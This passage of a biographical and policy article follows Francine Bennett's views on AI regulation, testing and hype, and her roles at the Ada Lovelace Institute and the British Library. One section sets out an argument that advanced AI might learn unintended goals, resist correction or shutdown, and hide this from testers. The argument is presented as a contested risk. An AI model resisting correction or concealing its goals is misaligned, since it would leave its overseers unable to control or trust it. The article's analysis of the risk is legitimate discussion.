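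The AI Fringe, a series of public events, ran in London and elsewhere that week to include people and subjects the summit left out. The AI Fringe report that followed doesn't name Bennett. The institute edited the report's chapter on civil society, but the chapter combines the views of six organisations, with a warning not to attribute them to any single organisation.

The institute also supported the Fringe's People's Panel, in which 11 members of the public spent four days attending talks, questioning experts and trying out AI tools. They asked for binding laws with real penalties, training for people whose jobs change, and something like an aircraft's black box to show what happened when an AI system goes wrong. Some left less afraid of AI. The panel showed that people who knew little about AI could make specific proposals within a week, though 11 people can't speak for the country.

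### Crash tests, restaurants and planning permission

Bennett gave a fuller account of her views in TechCrunch's *Francine Bennett uses data science to make AI more responsible*. She probably answered its questions in the last two months of 2023, since she referred to "this year's" summit.

Bennett thought the most pressing problem was that society had no shared idea of what it wanted AI to do. She suggested learning from safeguards in other fields: car makers crash-test new models, restaurants are liable if they give customers food poisoning, councils consult neighbours before granting planning permission, and people can appeal against officials' decisions. She asked what the equivalents for AI should be.

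The institute had already proposed some of these. Its recommendation on liability resembles the restaurant rule, and the AI ombudsman would help people challenge a decision. Planning permission is the most demanding of the four because the public gets a say before building starts.

Bennett's first piece of advice to AI developers was "to be willing sometimes not to build or to stop". She often saw teams add "guardrails" to a system that already had great momentum, without ever putting themselves in a position to stop. She similarly advised investors to ask how a company would know it needed to stop, and what it would do then.

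Her second was to understand how all kinds of people will experience the system. Developers who skip this can easily make life worse for people whose lives are very different from their own. Bennett was proudest of a technically modest project that used machine learning to look for unnoticed patterns in a hospital's reports of patient safety incidents, so that staff could improve care.

Her example of good practice was an algorithmic impact assessment that the institute had developed with the NHS. Before a developer gets health data for an AI system, it should work out how the system might affect society, drawing on the experiences of the people and communities it could affect. The timing matters because it's much easier to change or abandon a system before anyone depends on it. The NHS can insist on the assessment because it controls data the developer needs. The method's main limitation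 is that the NHS has no such power over companies that don't need its data, such as those that train their models on text from the internet.

The interview also shows a disagreement between Bennett and Bengio that the panel had mostly left undiscussed. Bennett said it was easy to see AI as unknowable and uncontrollable, but "it's really just a toolset", and she wanted people to feel able to take charge of it. Bengio warned that even the experts didn't know how to make these systems do what they intended. If Bengio was right, confident users and good regulators would not be enough for the most powerful models, and being willing to stop would matter even more.

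### Testing without powers

At Chatham House, Bengio had backed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises the science for governments. He got part of what he wanted after the Bletchley summit, when representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN contributed to a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Bengio chaired the report, and the UK's new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its secretariat.

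The domestic regulation that Bennett had asked for made less progress. Britain still had no binding rules for advanced AI on 17 May 2024, when the Ada Lovelace Institute published a critical article about the AI Safety Institute's first six months. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits the argument to Davies, Strait and Birtwistle.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), which draws on conversations with dozens of specialists in testing AI, gives three reasons why tests of a model can't show that it is safe. Developers can game a test, for example by training the model on the test questions. Small changes to a model can remove its safety features, so the version that the government tests may behave differently from the one the public gets. Safety also depends on where and how people use a product, so a test of GPT-4 reveals little about the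 safety of a medical app built on it.

The voluntary agreements that the institute had welcomed in 2023 weren't working well either. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had agreed before the summit to let the government test new models before release. According to press reports cited in the article, three of the four major developers had not done so for their latest models. Testers who did get access could usually only prompt the models and study the answers, without seeing the training data.

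The article therefore called for laws to force companies to hand over models and training data, and to let the AI Safety Institute and other regulators block unsafe releases. It compared the existing system to one in which drug companies set the standards for their own drugs and the regulator can't refuse approval. It concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers". A proper system might cost more than £100m a year, perhaps partly covered by industry fees.

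The case for compulsory access is strong, because a company can ignore a voluntary promise. The case for blocking releases is harder to reconcile with the rest of the article, because if tests reveal so little about a model's safety, a regulator would often have poor grounds for a ban. The article proposed addressing this by testing products where people use them, together with the regulators for health, finance and other sectors. That could work for a medical app, but it would be slow for a general-purpose assistant with thousands of uses. The AI Safety Institute had never offered its tests as proof that a model was safe.

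## Views and roles after the directorship (June 2024 to December 2026)

Bennett rejoined the Ada Lovelace Institute's board in June 2024 and still seems to be on it. She declared the position in the British Library's register of interests in February 2026, and its profile of her listed her as a current member that August.

That is slightly longer than the rules seem to allow. Members serve for three years and can renew once, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Oversight Board*, a notice from around autumn 2025 seeking up to four new members. Bennett would have reached six years in 2025 if her time were counted continuously from 2019. Her 13 months as interim director probably explain the difference. If those months didn't count, her time would run out during 2026 or soon after. If she started a new term on her return, it would last until June 2027. The institute doesn't seem to have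 published the dates of her terms.

Board members attend four or five half-day meetings a year, work no more than six days in all, and are paid £3,000. Unlike the trustees of DataKind UK, they aren't legally responsible for the organisation, because the institute is part of the Nuffield Foundation and the foundation's own trustees have the final say. The notice describes board members as "critical friends".

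Bennett's main paid work appears to be consultancy. She is the director and only shareholder of Hidden Layer London Ltd, which advises on AI. The British Library's register lists four of its clients: the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the Alan Turing Institute, the satellite company Viasat and Pleo, which sells company payment cards. It gives no dates or details of the work. DSIT is responsible for the government's AI policy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, where Bennett is a board member, regularly criticises that policy and tries to influence the department.

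### The British Library

By March 2023, Bennett was on the British Library's Advisory Council, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's announcement of her interim job. The council dates from the British Library Act 1972 and can advise on any of the Library's services. According to the British Library, the council's members represent the Library's various users and now include the chief executive of Wikimedia UK and the chief strategy officer of the publisher RELX, but Bennett is no longer a member.

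On 1 October 2025 she moved up to the Board, which runs the Library. Its members approve the annual budget and share responsibility for the proper use of public money. Bennett's first term ends on 30 September 2029. Members can normally serve two terms in a row, so she could stay until 2033.

She also chairs the Digital Portfolio Committee, which the Board agreed to create in December 2023, two months after a cyber-attack cut the British Library off from many of its systems. According to the Library's annual report for 2024/25, the committee oversees three programmes: Rebuild and Renew, which is the recovery from the attack; the modernisation of library services, including a new system for managing the collections; and the Library's digital strategy. The committee also monitors cyber security and has brought in two outside experts to help.

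The recovery was far from finished when Bennett arrived. After the attack, staff had to replace the library management system with manual processes, which internal auditors found needed improvement. In September 2024 the Library introduced an app and digital forms as a stopgap until the new system was ready, and the auditors rated these much more highly. At the end of March 2025, all seven of the Library's main strategic risks were still above the level the Board was willing to accept. The committee had met eight times in the previous year and planned to meet five times a year from then on, with informal monthly calls.

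Bennett's predecessor as chair was Jeremy Silver, a former head of Digital Catapult, a government-funded technology centre. In November 2025 Silver became the British Library's interim chief executive after Rebecca Lawrence left, according to the Library's *Dr Jeremy Silver*. That put him in charge of the programmes he had been checking, so the committee needed a new chair. A Library statement from that month still listed Silver as chair, so Bennett took over between then and August 2026. The Library has not yet published an account of the committee's work under her.

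### The December 2024 interview

No article or talk by Bennett from 2025 or 2026 is easy to find, so the fullest source for her opinions since the directorship is a podcast interview that Infosys published on 19 December 2024. The interviewer was Kate Bevan, a technology journalist who works for the company's research arm.

Bennett's first complaint was that the group with real influence had shrunk as AI became fashionable, although many people had been building interesting things with data for years. She described the group's leaders as "typically white male, Californian, 30-somethings". She was reluctant to say that AI needed more women, because it sounded tokenistic and she wanted to be in a room for being good at her job. She argued that the technology moves so fast that its makers rely on their own judgment, which may be wrong for people with different lives.

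She gave the example of image generators. People choose which pictures a model learns from and which images it should refuse to make, and neither choice is purely technical. She also thought a more mixed group would choose different problems to work on. She pointed to the amount of effort going into weapons, which she said ("to massively stereotype") might appeal more to men.

The point about image generators is much stronger than the one about weapons. Governments pay for weapons because of wars and rivals, and would probably keep doing so whoever ran the AI companies. "Californian" was also too simple, since Google DeepMind is run from London, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. That release spread AI development more widely but gave ordinary people little more say in it.

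Bennett had "enormous" sympathy for the officials working on regulation. They wanted rules that protect people, but they were also very anxious about missing out on an important industry, and they could not yet know some of what they needed to know. She still wanted them to act earlier than governments had with social media, when governments waited for harm to appear before asking what to do about it.

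She didn't propose a particular law, and it's hard to write rules against harms that nobody can yet describe. But her other request, for more openness, is a partial answer. She thought governments could go "a lot further" in making companies reveal what goes into their data and models and how they work. A government can demand that without knowing which harms to expect, and what it learns may help it write better rules later. The EU had already started with its AI Act, which requires companies to publish a summary of the training data for general-purpose models released since August 2025. Revealing how models work is more difficult, since even the developers can't fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer.

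Her advice to businesses was more practical. She told them to decide what outcome they wanted before thinking about AI. That might be more productive staff or better customer service. A company could then check whether AI would help. If its data weren't good enough or the technology wasn't yet precise enough, it could fix the data or "park" the idea for some months. Bennett had seen things go wrong when leaders started from excitement about AI and then looked for somewhere to use it.

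She thought most companies would gain from better data whatever else they did, because both simple and advanced tools benefit from it. She had seen older machine learning, which makes predictions from past data, work very well in online businesses, where it helps prioritise work and allocate people and money. People had used it often enough to know how it fails. She had so far seen "some interesting experiments" with generative AI, and thought customer service and summarising were its most promising uses.

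This is sensible advice, though it's also what you would expect from someone who had spent years selling data services. But cleaning up a large company's data can take years, and a newer model may be able to use the data without the cleanup.

Bennett was optimistic about AI's effect on jobs. She said AI could take over drudgery, as computers had: bookkeepers no longer write out columns of figures, and lifts have buttons instead of operators. She didn't say whether AI was more likely to remove the dull part of a job, as happened to bookkeepers, or the whole job, as happened to lift operators.

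### Whether AI will kill us

Bevan ends every interview by asking whether AI is going to kill us. Bennett said no. She named two problems she considered real, AI's energy use and the concentration of power, and said people rarely discussed the second. She also thought climate change would kill us before AI did. The remark was offhand, but consistent with her earlier work rating data centres by their carbon emissions.

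Some researchers who build these systems are much less sure. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which is research on making AI behave as its developers intend. In September 2026 he gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of human extinction within a decade, as the Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reported in *AISN #81*. He considered current models low-risk but was worried about their successors.

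The argument starts from the fact that alignment is unsolved, as Yoshua Bengio had told the Chatham House panel. Developers train a model instead of writing out its goals, so it may learn goals slightly different from the ones they intended, and tests may not reveal the difference. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more money and computing power and isn't switched off. So a system that planned much better than people do could have reasons to resist correction, and might be able to hide this until it was too late to stop it. Competition between companies adds to the danger, as Bengio had also warned.

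Each step is open to dispute. Future models may have no lasting goals of their own, or developers may find reliable ways to detect bad ones. A figure like 10 percent is a judgment, since there are no past cases to calculate it from. Bennett gave no reasons for her "No", but a year earlier she had called AI "really just a toolset" in her TechCrunch interview. If that stays true, the argument fails at an early step.

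The two answers are also closer than they look. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10 percent thinks humanity will probably survive, and could also answer "no" to Bevan's question. But people wouldn't board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. How large a risk Bennett would accept is what matters for policy, and a one-word answer can't show that.

### The forecast of a slowdown

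Bevan had also asked whether AI was at the top of its hype cycle. Bennett replied that it was "going to slow down a lot in the next year", because people expected more than anyone could deliver quickly. She said the comment might make a fool of her. She thought generative AI would probably prove "quite significant" in the longer term, and that even the existing tools would take time to have their full effect.

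She didn't say what would slow down. The question was about hype, so she probably meant the excitement and the benefits, but she could also have meant the technology. Many people expected the technology to slow down at the time. In November 2024, Reuters and Bloomberg had reported that leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from building larger models.

AI progress did not slow down. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best result was about an hour. Until then, METR had found that the figure doubled roughly every seven months, which would have brought it to just over two hours by November. That month, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate was very uncertain,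 ranging from under two hours to more than twenty, so a slowdown was just about possible on that result alone.

Results from the next year removed most of the doubt. METR (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software, and the newer ones are harder, so the figures from the two years aren't strictly comparable. But if the old trend had continued, the time horizon would have been only about seven hours.

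Investment also kept growing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $246bn on data centres and other long-term assets in 2024, according to the Financial Times. In 2025 they spent about $410bn, according to Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Their plans for 2026, as listed by Fortune (October 2026) in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, add up to as much as $740bn. AI is the main reason for the increase, though not all of the money is for AI. Very few companies can spend on that scale, which gives some support to Bennett's worry about concentrated power.

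Her prediction about the benefits was more accurate. Ten months after the interview, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design and architecture. The best agent's work was at least as good as a professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anyone who had hoped to replace freelancers with AI in 2025 would have been disappointed, much as Bennett predicted.

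By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 41.3 percent, as Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That improvement has not yet had a clear effect on the wider economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (November 2026) estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effects of the stock market boom. This growth comes from spending on AI and would happen for a while even if the tools were useless. Furman called the signs that AI was making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

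If Bennett meant the technology and the money, she was wrong about them, but she was roughly right that the benefits would take longer than people hoped. Her advice to set an idea aside until the technology is ready has also held up fairly well, though the wait can be short. A company that tried an AI agent on freelance projects in October 2025 had good reason to give up on it, but also to try again by the end of 2026.
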